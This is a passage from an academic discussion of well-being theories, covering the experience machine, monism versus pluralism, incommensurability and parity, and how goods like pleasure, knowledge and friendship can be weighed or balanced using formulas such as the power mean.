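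Weijers's results suggest that status quo bias is only part of the explanation. Between Nozick's case and the refined Boris case, the share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points. According to his slides, 16 of those came from removing irrelevant factors, 12 from making the choice for a stranger, and 12 from having Boris already live half his life in each place. About a third of those who refused Nozick's original offer gave reasons that the case excludes, such as the risk that the machine might break down. In a 2018 study by Guido Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality misread the case in a similar way, compared with 39% of other people. Bramble doubted that a machine could supply the full pleasures of love and friendship, because artificial intelligence was then so poor at conversation and gesture, but Nozick stipulates that it can.

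People's choices also depend on how the experiences are produced. *Nozick's experience machine* (Hindriks and Douven, 2018) compared the machine with a pill that improves a person's experiences. Buscicchi reports in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that 29% accepted the machine and 53% the pill. But accepting the pill does not mean giving up real friends, because people who take it still live among them.

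Rowland objects that the case of Boris cannot show whether people are hedonists. Someone may think that contact with reality is good in itself and still advise Boris to choose the machine, because it offers so much more pleasure. De Brigard's figures fit this reading, since far more students were willing to leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. When Rowland made life in the machine and life in reality equally happy, 73 of 81 people chose reality.

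Buscicchi considers that study badly flawed because participants could not answer that the lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said that it made no difference. Most said that reality matters in itself. A second objection, which Weijers and Nicholls (2018) call the "freebie problem", is harder to answer. If two lives are equally pleasant, even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true should choose the real one, in case reality turns out to matter. Choosing it sacrifices no pleasure, so the choice could reflect a very slight belief in the value of reality. The explanations suggest that most participants had a stronger belief than that, but not how much pleasure they would have given up.

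In the surveys about family and friends, most people were willing to enter a machine once their friends and relatives had done so, although they would meet only simulated versions of them. Weijers concludes that losing one's existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. The surveys don't support such an exact estimate, because they record how many people changed their answer, not how much each person valued reality. But they do suggest that much of what people want from reality is the company of particular people.

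These surveys support the view that most people count something besides pleasure as good for them, but they do not establish a stable rate at which people would trade one for the other. People's preference for reality also does not directly show that reality is good for them. Buscicchi thinks the best version of the argument is that reality's value best explains the preference, but a hedonist can offer another explanation.

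### The hedonist's reply

Crisp thinks hedonists should admit that the machine seems a bad choice and then explain why it would seem so even if hedonism were true. People who aim directly at pleasure tend not to find it. Someone who keeps asking herself whether she is enjoying a game cannot lose herself in it. People who value games and friends for their own sake will probably get more pleasure from them. A hedonist therefore has reason to want people to value friends this way, and should expect such people to recoil from the machine. Some utilitarians defend common-sense morality in the same two-level way, arguing that people do more good by following ordinary moral rules than by calculating consequences at every turn.

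This reply plausibly explains why people dislike the machine, however good the machine is. It is less successful as a reason for hedonists to keep choosing friends over the machine. Hedonists hold that valuing friends for their own sake is itself a means to pleasure, so it can lose its value like any other means. Nozick's machine does not even require people to give up this attitude, because a user would believe she had friends, care about them for their own sake, and get all the pleasure that caring brings.

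A hedonist might answer that people cannot enjoy friendship fully if they are always ready to exchange their friends for something better. Suppose loyal friendship brings 10 units of pleasure a year and a substitute, perhaps an AI companion, would bring 11. If being ready to make such exchanges makes relationships shallower and so reduces pleasure by 3 units a year, the hedonist should advise loyalty, since 11 − 3 is less than 10. If the substitute brought 20 units, she should advise the exchange. If the exchange were permanent, as in Nozick's later version, there would be no later friendships to make shallower, so she should advise it even at 11 units.

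A list theorist might also accept the substitute at 20, but only if she thought the extra pleasure outweighed the loss of the friendship. The hedonist would make the permanent exchange for any gain in pleasure.

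## How a theory with several goods can weigh them

A list theorist who values both friendship and pleasure has to decide how much pleasure would make up for the loss of a friend. A hedonist seems to escape this question, because she counts only the pleasure. Philosophers call her view monism about well-being and most objective-list theories pluralism. According to Lin (2015), in *Monism and pluralism*, a monist thinks that whenever two things are good for someone in themselves, they are good for the same reason, and a pluralist denies this. Most desire theorists are monists too, since they think everything good for a person is good because the person wants it.

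Monists can pose a dilemma for pluralists. Suppose a list theorist would exchange one unit of knowledge for three of entertainment. If something justifies this rate, it seems to be that a unit of knowledge provides three times as much of some quantity as a unit of entertainment does. That quantity then looks like the only real good, and knowledge and entertainment are just two ways of getting it. If nothing justifies the rate, her choices between the goods are arbitrary, since she might as well have chosen two units or ten.

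### A scale without a further good

Heathwood (2015), in *Monism and Pluralism about Value*, describes an argument that pluralists have a common scale. If an hour of enjoyment is good for someone, there is presumably a fact about how good it is, and the same goes for an hour spent gaining understanding. How good each hour is is an amount of value, so either one amount is greater or they are equal.

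But value need not be a further good alongside enjoyment and understanding. As Heathwood remarks, people have reason to want the valuable thing, not its value. A list theorist's score for a life, like a hedonist's, measures how well that life goes for the person living it. The list theorist is still a pluralist by Lin's definition, because she thinks knowledge adds to the score simply by being knowledge, and entertainment by being entertainment.

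According to Elinor Mason's *Value Pluralism* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2006), the philosopher James Griffin thought people could have such a "super-scale" for comparing goods without a "super-value" behind it. They rank options by considering what the options are like, and the quantities come afterwards. Suppose that someone who has thought carefully about lectures and films would give up a lecture for four films but not for two, and doesn't mind either way at three. We can then use her judgement to score a film at 1 and a lecture at 3, though these scores don't explain why she judged as she did.

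Griffin said his scale measured "worth to one's life", and Mason finds it hard to see what this could be if not a super-value. Michael Stocker, another pluralist, compares lying on a beach with discussing philosophy by asking which would make for a better-spent day. Heathwood finds it hard to tell whether Stocker and Griffin are doing more than introducing a value under another name. They may not be, but this should trouble only pluralists who deny that overall well-being exists. Other list theorists can accept that worth to one's life is simply well-being, and that friendship and knowledge each contribute to it in their own right.

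A monist can still ask why a lecture is worth three films and not two. Many pluralists appeal to what Aristotle called practical wisdom, the good judgement of an experienced person who sees what to do without working it out from a rule. Mason objects that this ability remains mysterious until someone explains how it works. It also gives us no way to decide between two people who both seem wise but settle on different rates.

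### Comparing without a common unit

The other half of the dilemma assumes that choices between goods are arbitrary unless there is an exact rate. Ruth Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on the subject separates two ideas that philosophers often confuse. Two things are incommensurable if no common unit measures both precisely, and incomparable if they can't be compared at all. One act can be morally better than another without being better by an exact amount, such as 2.34 units. Someone choosing between two options needs to know only which is better, so the lack of a common unit need not make the choice arbitrary.

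Chang adds that a comparison always concerns some respect in which things can be better or worse, and she calls this respect a covering value. For example, chalk and cheese can be compared as housewarming gifts, though they seem impossible to compare when no covering value is given. For lectures and films, the covering value here is the well-being of the person who attends them.

Some philosophers think that certain goods are too different in kind to be compared even then. Chang replies that Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter, so if Mozart and Michelangelo can't be compared in creativity, the reason can't be that one composed and the other painted. In an example closer to well-being, Heathwood says that understanding Einstein's theory of relativity is surely better than enjoying one lick of a lollipop.

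Chang also argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable. The argument uses a series of painters, running from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, in which each is slightly more creative than the last. If Mozart is comparable with one painter in the series, a tiny improvement should not make the next one incomparable with him, so he must be comparable with them all. This argument is less secure than the example of Talentlessi, which is convincing without the series. It resembles the ancient paradox in which removing one grain never seems to stop a heap from being a heap, so a single grain must be a heap. Elson (2014) argues in *Heaps and Chains* that "is comparable with" is vague in the same way as "heap".

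Such extreme cases show that different goods can sometimes be compared. They rule out some rates, such as any that would put the lick of the lollipop ahead of relativity, but they do not establish a single rate. By collecting less extreme judgements, a list theorist might become confident that a lecture is worth more than two films and less than four. She could then justifiably refuse to give up a lecture for one film and agree to give it up for five, but she would not yet know whether to give it up for three.

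### What the better option leaves out

Someone who gives up a lecture for five films may still regret missing the lecture. Stocker based an argument for pluralism on such regret, and Heathwood explains the argument with two choices. If a day on the beach would be better for someone than a day of philosophy, she might choose the beach and still reasonably regret the understanding she missed. She would have nothing to regret if she chose a large chocolate milkshake over a medium one. Stocker took this difference as evidence that pleasure and understanding are valuable in different ways, so that more of one does not fully make up for less of the other. If he is right, it is unclear what a tradeoff rate between them could mean.

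Thomas Hurka replied that regret requires different goods but not different kinds of value. The understanding was good and quite unlike the pleasure of the beach, which is enough to make it reasonable to regret missing it. As Heathwood points out, a hedonist can say the same about the pleasures of sunbathing and conversation, which feel very different. So reasonable regret does not favour pluralism over monism.

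Others suggest that people in such cases regret only that they can't have both options. Heathwood doubts this explanation, because someone might wish she could have both milkshakes without thinking it reasonable to regret passing up the smaller one.

Hurka's reply also removes the threat to tradeoff rates. A list theorist who says that five films make up for a lost lecture means that the person is at least as well off overall, which can be true even if that person still wishes she had heard the lecture.

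### The small-improvement argument

Some comparisons remain difficult even after long thought. Chang adapts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone compares a career as a clarinettist with one as a lawyer and judges that neither would be better. The clarinettist's salary then rises by ten dollars. The raise makes the musical career slightly better than it was, but does not seem to make it better than the legal one. If the careers had been exactly equal, the extra ten dollars would have made the musical career better. So it seems that they were not equal, even though neither was better.

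The general pattern is that option A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved version, A+, is better than A but not better than B. No theory that gives every option a single score allows this pattern. If neither A nor B scores higher, they must have the same score, say 50, so an A+ that scores 50.1 is better than B.

The pattern does arise if weights are imprecise. Suppose a list theorist says only that a unit of knowledge is worth between 2 and 4 units of entertainment. Life A has 10 units of knowledge, life B has 30 units of entertainment, and they are otherwise alike. A is then worth between 20 and 40 units of entertainment, and B is worth 30. Adding one unit of entertainment to A raises its range to between 21 and 41, which still doesn't put it clearly ahead.

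The simplest response to the argument is that people don't know enough to make the first judgement. Donald Regan thinks that either one career is better or the two are equal, and that nobody is entitled to rule out that one is better in such a difficult case. Chang replies by imagining a committee that compares two philosophers for a job. Its members read all the candidates' work, consult experts, and conclude that neither has more philosophical talent, not merely that they can't tell who has more. Her example makes ignorance a less natural explanation, though careful experts might still overlook a small difference.

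Raz concludes that the careers are incomparable, meaning it is not true that one is better than the other or that they are equally good. On this view, it is false in the numerical example that A is better than B, and false that B is better than A, because neither scores higher under every acceptable weight.

John Broome argues instead that "better than" is vague. Just as it can be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald, it might be neither true nor false that the clarinettist's career is better. In the example, each weight between 2 and 4 would be an acceptable way of making "better" precise. Weights below 3 put B ahead, weights above 3 put A ahead, and a weight of 3 makes them equal. Each weight therefore gives a complete ranking, but nothing determines which ranking is correct.

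We cannot use the small-improvement argument to choose between these two explanations, as Nicolas Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008). Chang accepts that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness.

She herself thinks the careers can be compared, but that a fourth relation holds between them, which she calls being "on a par". To explain it, she points out that London and Glasgow are 345 air miles apart, a distance that has a size but no direction. Two careers might similarly differ in value without the difference favouring either, whereas equally good careers would not differ in value at all.

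Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, defends this view by elimination. She uses the small-improvement argument to exclude "better", "worse" and "equally good", and a chain of small steps to exclude incomparability, so the case for parity depends partly on the kind of chain that Elson criticizes. Against vagueness, she argues that even if people arbitrarily stipulated that one career was better, that would not settle how the two really compare. Vagueness and incomparability could also both occur. *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, a paper from Lund University, questions Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for cases where none of the three ordinary relations holds.

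These disagreements concern lives that are close in value. If life B had only 15 units of entertainment, A would be better at every weight between 2 and 4, whichever explanation is right. When the ranges overlap, people who accept several goods need some other way to choose, but so do people who think only one thing is good.

### Weights for a hedonist

Hedonists can face the same hard choices. Chang notes that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. For example, lying in the sun gives a lazy pleasure, while hearing long-awaited good news gives a sharp one. Someone who cared only about pleasure might be unable to say which of two careers was better, and a small rise in salary might not help her decide.

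A hedonist also has to choose weights when measuring the amount of pleasure, by deciding how much extra intensity makes up for a shorter duration. The table uses invented numbers to compare a long, mild pleasure with a short, intense one.

| | Intensity | Hours | Intensity × hours | Intensity squared × hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying in the sun | 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Celebrating good news | 6 | 2 | 12 | 72 |

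Multiplying intensity by hours makes the two equally good, while squaring the intensity first makes the celebration three times as good. Either formula is consistent with the claim that only pleasure is good. Even simple multiplication assumes that an hour at intensity 6 is worth three times as much as an hour at intensity 2.

The philosopher Franz Brentano ridiculed such arithmetic, including the idea that the pleasure of a good cigar, increased 127 or 1,077 times, would equal the pleasure of listening to a Beethoven symphony. Heathwood is not sure Brentano was right, and points out that one pleasure could be stronger than another even if there were no exact ratio between them. A hedonist could then rank equally long pleasures, but she couldn't work out from that ranking how many hours of the cigar would make up for missing the symphony.

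A hedonist who follows Mill may deny that any number of hours would be enough. Griffin named two versions of this idea, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* explains. One value "trumps" another if any amount of it, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. "Discontinuity" is a weaker claim, for example that enough of one value outranks any amount of the other. In either case, the two values have no ordinary tradeoff rate.

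Hedonists also have to weigh pleasure against pain. Suppose a day contains 10 units of pleasure and 4 of pain. If a unit of pain counts as much as a unit of pleasure, the day has a balance of 10 − 4 = 6. If pain counts three times as much, the balance is 10 − (3 × 4) = −2, and the day is worse for the person than one with no pleasure or pain at all.

Heathwood finds pleasure easier to compare with pain than with understanding, and thinks the nature of pleasure may explain why. On one theory, an experience is pleasant if the person wants to be having it at the time, and painful if they want not to be having it. A hedonist could then compare pleasure with pain by comparing how strong these wants are. But she would need a way to measure desire, and desire theorists have their own difficulties assigning weights.

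### Weights for a desire theorist

A desire theorist can weigh lectures against films by how strongly the person wants each. Chris Kelly used a similar idea to argue that all goods are comparable. As Heathwood reports, Kelly thinks an ideally reasonable person would want each good as much as it is worth. If any two desires can be compared in strength, then any two goods can be compared in value.

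Strengths of desire may not always be comparable. Mason describes someone who wants both a hot bath and a doughnut, each for its particular nature, and who may be unable to choose between them. Griffin thought that even an informed person might want a certain amount of one thing more than any amount of another.

A desire theorist also has to decide how to weigh the number of desires against their strength. Suppose a composer has a desire of strength 9 to finish a symphony, and ten desires of strength 1 about her house. If we add strengths, as Parfit's summative version does, the result depends on how we count her desires. If we count the ten small desires separately, they total 10, so fulfilling all of them is better for her than finishing the symphony. But we could also say that she has a single desire for a pleasant house, with a strength of perhaps 5, and then finishing the symphony is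 better.

Desires that change over time are also hard to weigh. Suppose that from age twenty to fifty the composer wants above all to spend her whole life in music, and then comes to prefer gardening. If only present desires count, she should take up gardening. If past desires count in proportion to how long she had them, thirty years of wanting a life in music might outweigh her new preference. We can't tell which desires matter when they conflict just from the claim that well-being consists in getting what one wants.

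Counting only informed desires may settle some of these cases, since the composer might have wanted something different at twenty if she had known how she would change. But Griffin warned that desire theories risk becoming plausible only by ceasing to be desire theories, because they come to emphasize the features that make something worth wanting rather than the wanting itself. Mason adds that whatever determines which desires count may itself be a second value.

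### Whether pluralists have more to explain

Every theory needs weights, but pluralists usually need more of them. Fletcher's list has six goods, so fixing their relative weights would take five independent exchange rates. Since pleasure is on the list, he also has to weigh its intensity against its duration, like a hedonist. Once hedonists have settled how to measure pleasure and pain, they can treat the weighing of friends against films as a factual question about how much pleasure each brings.

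A theory with several goods may have less to weigh than it seems if few things are bad in themselves. Rice argues in *Objective List Theories and Ill-Being* that false beliefs, unhealthy relationships and failed projects do not directly make a person worse off. They may have bad effects, or prevent someone from having knowledge, friendship or achievement. If he is right, a list theorist doesn't need a separate weight for the opposite of each good.

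Unexplained rates still give monists some advantage, since a theory that leaves less unexplained is better, other things being equal. Fletcher replies to a similar complaint about his list of goods by saying that every explanation stops somewhere. A hedonist has no informative answer when asked why pleasure alone is good, and a desire theorist has none when asked why wanting something makes it good. This reply defends the list better than it defends a particular set of weights, because someone could accept all six goods and still wonder why one counts twice as much as another.

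A simpler theory is better only if it doesn't leave out something that is good for people. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) argues that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with one good to a theory with several, and that people's considered judgements support several.

Lin (2014), in *Pluralism About Well-Being*, defends pluralism without assuming a particular list of goods. He starts from the claim that each pleasure makes a person better off in one respect at exactly the times when she feels it. He argues that this requires a good that can benefit her only at those times, and then that there must be at least one other good. A hedonist can accept the first conclusion and reject the second. If Lin's argument succeeds, people can know that there is more than one basic good or bad without being able to name any of them or say how much each is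 worth.

The difficulty of finding weights is therefore a weak objection to pluralism in particular. A monist who removes friendship from the list of goods has one fewer weight to justify, but she still needs an independent reason to think friendship is not good in itself.

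## Balance, diminishing returns and goods that depend on each other

In the examples so far, a good had the same weight no matter how much of it a person already had. The list theorist would refuse to give up a lecture for one film, whether the person had attended one lecture that month or twenty. Few people think about their own lives this way, and after twenty lectures most would welcome a film. Some philosophers therefore think that how well a life goes depends less on fixed weights than on how the goods in it combine.

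### Three reasons to prefer a mixture

Suppose one life contains 8 units of knowledge and 2 of friendship (8, 2), and another contains 5 of each (5, 5). Many people would prefer the second, though both contain 10 units in total. At least three claims could justify that preference, and they are easily confused.

One is that goods have diminishing returns, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. If each good contributes the square root of its amount, the first life scores √8 + √2, or about 4.2, and the second scores √5 + √5, or about 4.5. The goods still don't affect each other, because what another unit of knowledge adds depends only on how much knowledge the person has. A hedonist can accept diminishing returns for films and other means to pleasure.

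Another is that the goods are complements, meaning that one is worth more when the other is present. Someone who knows a lot about birds may get more from that knowledge if she has friends to go birdwatching with. If we multiply the two amounts, the lives score 8 × 2 = 16 and 5 × 5 = 25. An extra unit of knowledge then adds 2 to the first life and 5 to the second, because the second contains more friendship. Neither good has diminishing returns here, since a tenth unit of knowledge adds as much as the ninth if friendship stays the same.

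Balance might instead be good in itself. We could add up the goods and subtract half the gap between them, so a life with 8 units of one good and 2 of the other scores 10 − 3 = 7, while a life with 5 of each scores 10 − 0 = 10. But if we subtract twice the gap, (5, 5) scores 10 and (5, 10) scores only 15 − 10 = 5, so someone who gained five units of friendship and lost nothing would be worse off. That conflicts with dominance, which the hedonist, the desire theorist and the list theorist all accepted. Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, defends the value of balance but takes no position on whether it could ever justify this result.

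### The power mean

The weighted power mean is a single formula that covers many ways of combining goods. For two goods it is:

(w₁ × x₁^r + w₂ × x₂^r)^(1/r)

Here x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the goods, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights, which add up to 1. The substitution parameter, r, determines how easily one good makes up for a lack of the other. When r is 1, the formula gives the weighted arithmetic mean. As r approaches 0, the result approaches the weighted geometric mean, which for two equally weighted goods is the square root of their product. As r falls without limit, the result approaches the smaller of the two amounts. Economists often report the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), instead of r.

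The table weights the two goods equally. Its last column gives the tradeoff rate, in units of knowledge, for a very small loss of friendship in the first life.

| r | Mean | (8, 2) | (5, 5) | Tradeoff rate at (8, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0 | Geometric | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| −1 | Harmonic | 3.2 | 5 | 16 |
| No lower limit | Minimum | 2 | 5 | No amount is enough |

The rate is the ratio of the weights multiplied by (8/2)^(1 − r). At (5, 5) the second factor is always 1, so the rate depends only on the weights. The weights matter less as a life becomes more lopsided and as r falls.

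This can bring the theories closer together. When the hedonist and the list theorist added goods, the hedonist recommended ten evenings of films and the list theorist ten evenings of lectures. If they keep their weights for knowledge and entertainment (1 to 2 for the hedonist, 3 to 1 for the list theorist) but use a geometric mean, the hedonist recommends three lectures and seven films, and the list theorist seven lectures and three films. If both used the minimum, they would agree on five of each. Diminishing returns would also affect how far a strong optimizer pushed any one good. But the theorists might disagree about both r and the weights, and someone who thinks goods easily make up for each other will use a formula close to simple addition.

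Whether a life looks balanced also depends on the units. If we counted friendship in units a quarter of the size, the two lives would become (8, 8) and (5, 20), and the minimum would favour the first by 8 to 5. The geometric mean, which the United Nations uses in its Human Development Index, avoids this problem because its scores for the two lives, now 8 and 10, stay in the same proportion as before.

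### Well-rounded and specialised lives

Thomas Hurka defended balance in a 1987 article, "The Well-Rounded Life". He thinks the best lives do not concentrate too much on one good, and that people of modest ability can have the same proportion between their achievements as a Leonardo. His 2019 paper "On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good" puts the idea in terms of relative value, with knowledge counting for more compared with pleasure when a person has had less knowledge. A power mean works this way when r is below 1. Hurka concedes that an immense amount of pleasure could still make up for having nothing else. When r is ½, for example, a life with 40 units of pleasure and no knowledge scores 10, but the geometric mean scores it 0.

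Hammerton supports Hurka by comparing two people whose lives contain the same total quantity of goods. One is an exceptional moral leader with little time for learning, art or close relationships, and the other does moderately well in all of these. The second life seems better for the person living it. But it is hard to say what makes the totals equal. If a unit of any good is whatever adds a fixed amount to well-being, lives with equal totals are equally good and balance adds nothing. If we count units another way, such as by hours or skill, diminishing returns could explain the preference just as well.

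Someone who values balance may still have reason to specialise. People who divide their time among many pursuits may do none of them well, which Hurka calls the "dilettante's disadvantage". Suppose practice makes a person more productive, so that she can choose between achieving (5, 5), (9, 4) and (14, 1) in two pursuits. The totals are 10, 13 and 15, but the geometric means are 5, 6 and 3.7, so the middle option is best. Hurka similarly concludes that most people do best to specialise moderately.

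Charles Darwin, who found that scientific work had destroyed his enjoyment of poetry, is a harder case. The philosopher Hastings Rashdall asked who would want the origin of species to have gone undiscovered so that Darwin could keep enjoying Wordsworth. Darwin reportedly told one of his daughters that if he could live his life again, he would read a few lines of poetry every day.

Hammerton thinks both men were right. On his account, a life's meaning depends only on the quantity of goods in it, while well-being depends on both quantity and balance. A specialised life can therefore be more meaningful but less good for the person living it. He points out that people often name Einstein, Gandhi and Marie Curie as examples of meaningful lives, and all three concentrated on one or a few goods. Leonardo achieved things in many fields, but this does not seem to make his life more meaningful than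 theirs.

This is a defence of specialised lives, but it does not show that they are better for the specialist. It also does not settle whether Darwin's regret was about balance. Reading a few lines of poetry a day would have taken very little time from his science, so diminishing returns alone can explain why he would have been better off doing it.

Hammerton also discusses Parfit, who wrote poetry and played jazz trumpet as a student but later gave up nearly everything for philosophy, and took two holidays with his partner in 35 years. Hammerton grants that Parfit enjoyed the work, but thinks his life would seem unattractively lopsided even if a more varied life would have been no more pleasant. A hedonist would see no loss if the pleasure was equal, and a desire theorist would ask whether philosophy was what Parfit wanted most. Only someone who counts several goods, whether or not people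 want them, has a direct reason to say that Parfit chose badly for himself.

It is also unclear how fine-grained the balance should be. Susan Wolf argues in *Moral Saints* that someone who spends all their time feeding the hungry and healing the sick has no time to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or improve their backhand. She adds that no single one of these interests is necessary for a good life. So a person may need some variety without needing any particular pursuit.

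Whether a life is balanced also depends on the period considered. Antti Kauppinen's *Working Hard and Kicking Back* (2008) considers Angela, a diplomat who would achieve more by continuing her career but for whom retirement seems better. Her retirement might contain little achievement, but she has already achieved so much that this would hardly make her life as a whole lopsided.

### Goods that count only together

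Some theorists make goods depend on each other much more strongly. They rely on G. E. Moore's principle of organic unities, on which the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values its parts would have alone. Parfit suggested that knowledge, love and the awareness of beauty might have no value for people who take no pleasure in them, and that pleasure in many other things might also have no value. Well-being would then consist in having these goods while strongly wanting them. Kagan explores a similar theory, on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are objectively good.

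Hurka calls such a theory radical if neither part has any value alone, and moderate if each has some. The numbers below are invented.

| | Knowledge without enjoying it | Enjoying knowledge one only seems to have | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Moderate hybrid | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| Radical hybrid | 0 | 0 | 7 |

A hybrid theory requires a person to enjoy the objective good itself, not just to have some pleasure at the same time. Someone who enjoys a piece of chocolate while reading poetry without enjoying it has both an objective good and a pleasure, but does not meet this requirement. A power mean of total pleasure and total knowledge cannot capture the requirement because it uses only the amounts of each.

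Hurka also uses the chocolate example to argue that a hedonist who accepted the hybrid theory Parfit suggested would be giving up her view. Parfit presented the theory as a compromise on which hedonists and list theorists had each seen half the truth. But hedonists think pleasure is good simply because it is pleasure, and in that respect the pleasure of chocolate is as good as any other. The hybrid theory requires pleasure that fits a worthwhile object, and whether it fits does not depend on what anyone feels or wants.

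Hurka also doubts that the parts are worth so little alone. He imagines that Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money and would just as happily count blades of grass for the same pay. The imagined Woods has plenty of other pleasures, including walking down the fairways in the sun. A radical hybrid theorist must say that his golf does nothing to make his life better, but Hurka thinks his life is considerably better than if he had counted grass. In the opposite case, Aristotle may have enjoyed thinking he knew the laws of motion when he didn't. Hurka considers this enjoyment good too, because loving knowledge is a virtue even in someone who only believes he has it.

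The case for an organic unity is weaker if both parts are valuable alone. Every row of the table implies that knowledge one enjoys is better than knowledge one doesn't, so the nearly universal agreement on this point doesn't show that the goods are complements. A hybrid theorist has to show that enjoyment adds more when the knowledge is real, and Hurka finds this very hard to judge. Hurka (2024) does defend an organic unity elsewhere, arguing in a lecture that truth and justification are worth more when one helps to explain the other than when a belief merely happens to have both.

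### Pummer's lopsided lives

A radical hybrid theorist never has to say that knowledge could make up for a life without pleasure. Other pluralists may have to. Pummer uses such lives to argue for hedonism, and starts from two constraints:

- **No pleasure, no well-being.** A life without pleasure cannot be good overall, whatever else it contains.
- **Enough pain, limited well-being.** If a life has no pleasure and at least a certain amount of pain, its score cannot exceed some finite limit, whatever else it contains.

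Some pluralists reject the first constraint, so Pummer relies on the second. Hedonism satisfies both. A pluralist could satisfy the second by saying that other goods have limited value only in lives whose pain reaches a critical amount. Suppose that amount is 1,000 units and the limit is a score of 50. Two pleasureless lives are alike except that one contains 999.9 units of pain and the other 1,000. If knowledge and friendship increase equally in both, the first can eventually score a million while the second never passes 50. It is hard to believe that 0.1 units of pain could matter so much, a problem Pummer calls hypersensitivity.

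The geometric mean has the same problem with pleasure. A life with no pleasure scores 0, but one with 0.01 units of pleasure and a million units of other goods scores √10,000 = 100. Its score would rise without limit as the other goods increased.

Pluralists might reply that the critical amount of pain is vague. Pummer thinks this reply fails on two leading accounts of vagueness. On one, there is an exact amount that nobody can know. On the other, it is true that some exact amount is critical, but not true of any particular amount that it is the critical one. He leaves open whether another account would help. It also does not help to require a certain amount of pleasure, or to require that each good come with its own pleasure, as a hybrid theorist might, because two lives could still fall just on either side of the requirement.

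Another reply is that no life could contain unlimited knowledge or friendship. Pummer answers that a possible being could live for any length of time and keep gaining both. Some goods, such as taking pleasure in beauty, require pleasure. But we can imagine gradually reducing the pleasure until only the awareness of beauty is left, and then ask what that awareness is worth.

The remaining option is to limit the well-being that other goods can add, however much of them a life contains. Pummer supposes a limit of 1,000. For someone with 100 units of pleasure, 5 units of other goods might then add 300 and 200 units might add 999, while 500 units would add 999.99 and 20 million would add 999.999. Pummer finds it implausible that going from 5 to 200 units would make a large difference when going from 500 to 20 million would make almost none.

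This seems a less serious problem than hypersensitivity. Anyone who accepts diminishing returns already thinks that an increase matters less to a person who has plenty. They would also have to accept a ceiling, which diminishing returns alone don't imply, since square roots, for example, grow without limit. A harmonic mean does have a ceiling. With 5 units of pleasure and equal weights, a life could never score above 10, however much it had of the other good, and this ceiling would fall smoothly to zero as pleasure did. Pummer claims that limits lead to a further kind of hypersensitivity, about what counts as a single life, but he does not defend that claim in the chapter.

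Pummer also offers a version that far fewer people would reject. In the original case, all the pain might fall in the first half of a very long life, leaving the second half free for friends and discoveries. A pluralist could reasonably think such a life very good. So he considers a life with no pleasure and a great deal of pain at every moment, and says that its score must have a limit too.

Pluralists also have a new reply to the new case, which is that nobody in constant agony could learn much or be much of a friend. Pummer answers that we can imagine a being who lives a happy and accomplished life, but with every pleasure replaced by pain. He assumes that pain is a particular kind of feeling. If pain is instead an experience the person wants to be rid of, it is much less clear that such a being could exist, since her wants would have to change along with her feelings.

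Pummer thinks constraints like these favor simpler theories of well-being, and probably hedonism. But hedonists face a similar choice about Crisp's oyster. If no amount of faint pleasure could be better than a thousand years of ecstasy, they need either a sharp threshold of intensity or a limit on the value of duration. Pummer replies that the belief that longer pleasures are better is stronger than the belief that faint ones have limited value. A hedonist can accept that the oyster's life would eventually be better, but many people will find that no easier to believe than a limit on the value of knowledge.

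### Evidence on balanced needs

Psychologists have studied balance in people's lives, mostly within self-determination theory, which holds that everyone needs autonomy, competence and good relationships. In 2006, Kennon Sheldon and Christopher Niemiec proposed that well-being depends on how evenly people satisfy these needs as well as how much. In four studies, students who satisfied them evenly tended to report higher well-being.

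Sheldon and Niemiec measured imbalance with a difference score, which adds up the gaps between the ratings of each pair of needs. Someone who rates all three needs at 4 has a score of 0. Someone who rates them at 6, 4 and 2 has a score of 2 + 2 + 4 = 8, although both sets of ratings total 12. If the first person is happier, the reason may be balance or diminishing returns. If each need adds the square root of its rating to well-being, the first person's well-being is 6 and the second's is about 5.9, even though nothing is added for balance.

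*Psychological need satisfaction across work and personal life* (Fernet, Morin and colleagues, 2023) describes later results as mixed. Adolescents whose needs were unevenly satisfied across school, home, friends and jobs had lower well-being. But in two samples of employees, balance was only weakly correlated with intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake).

Fernet and colleagues also describe two criticisms of difference scores. The first is that the scores are redundant in a statistical model that already includes the needs. With three needs, for example, the score is always twice the gap between the highest and lowest ratings. The second is that the scores are very sensitive to measurement error, since a mistake in any one rating can make balanced needs look imbalanced. Newer studies use all the answers to estimate a person's overall level of satisfaction, then estimate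 how far satisfaction of each need departs from that level. These studies consistently link the overall level to outcomes such as burnout and anxiety, and many also find that imbalance matters.

Fernet and colleagues looked for balance between work and personal life in a study of 1,024 employees and found five groups. People whose needs were well satisfied in both areas did well, but so did two of the three groups whose needs were much better satisfied in one area than in the other. This suggests that a good home life can partly make up for a poor job, or the reverse, which any power mean except the minimum would allow.

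*Are Basic Psychological Needs Necessary* (Ding and Kuvaas, 2025) gives some support to the idea of a minimum. Ding and Kuvaas tested whether people can do well at work without satisfying each need, by looking for outcomes that rarely or never occurred when satisfaction of a need was below a certain level. Among 550 workers in Germany and 417 in Britain and the United States, the needs generally seemed necessary, especially for intrinsic motivation and vigour. If they are, too little satisfaction of one need would limit how well people do, however well they satisfy the others. But few people would combine high vigour with an unsatisfied need even if vigour simply tended to rise with need satisfaction, so the pattern alone does not establish a strict limit.

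## Common weights in well-being and poverty indices

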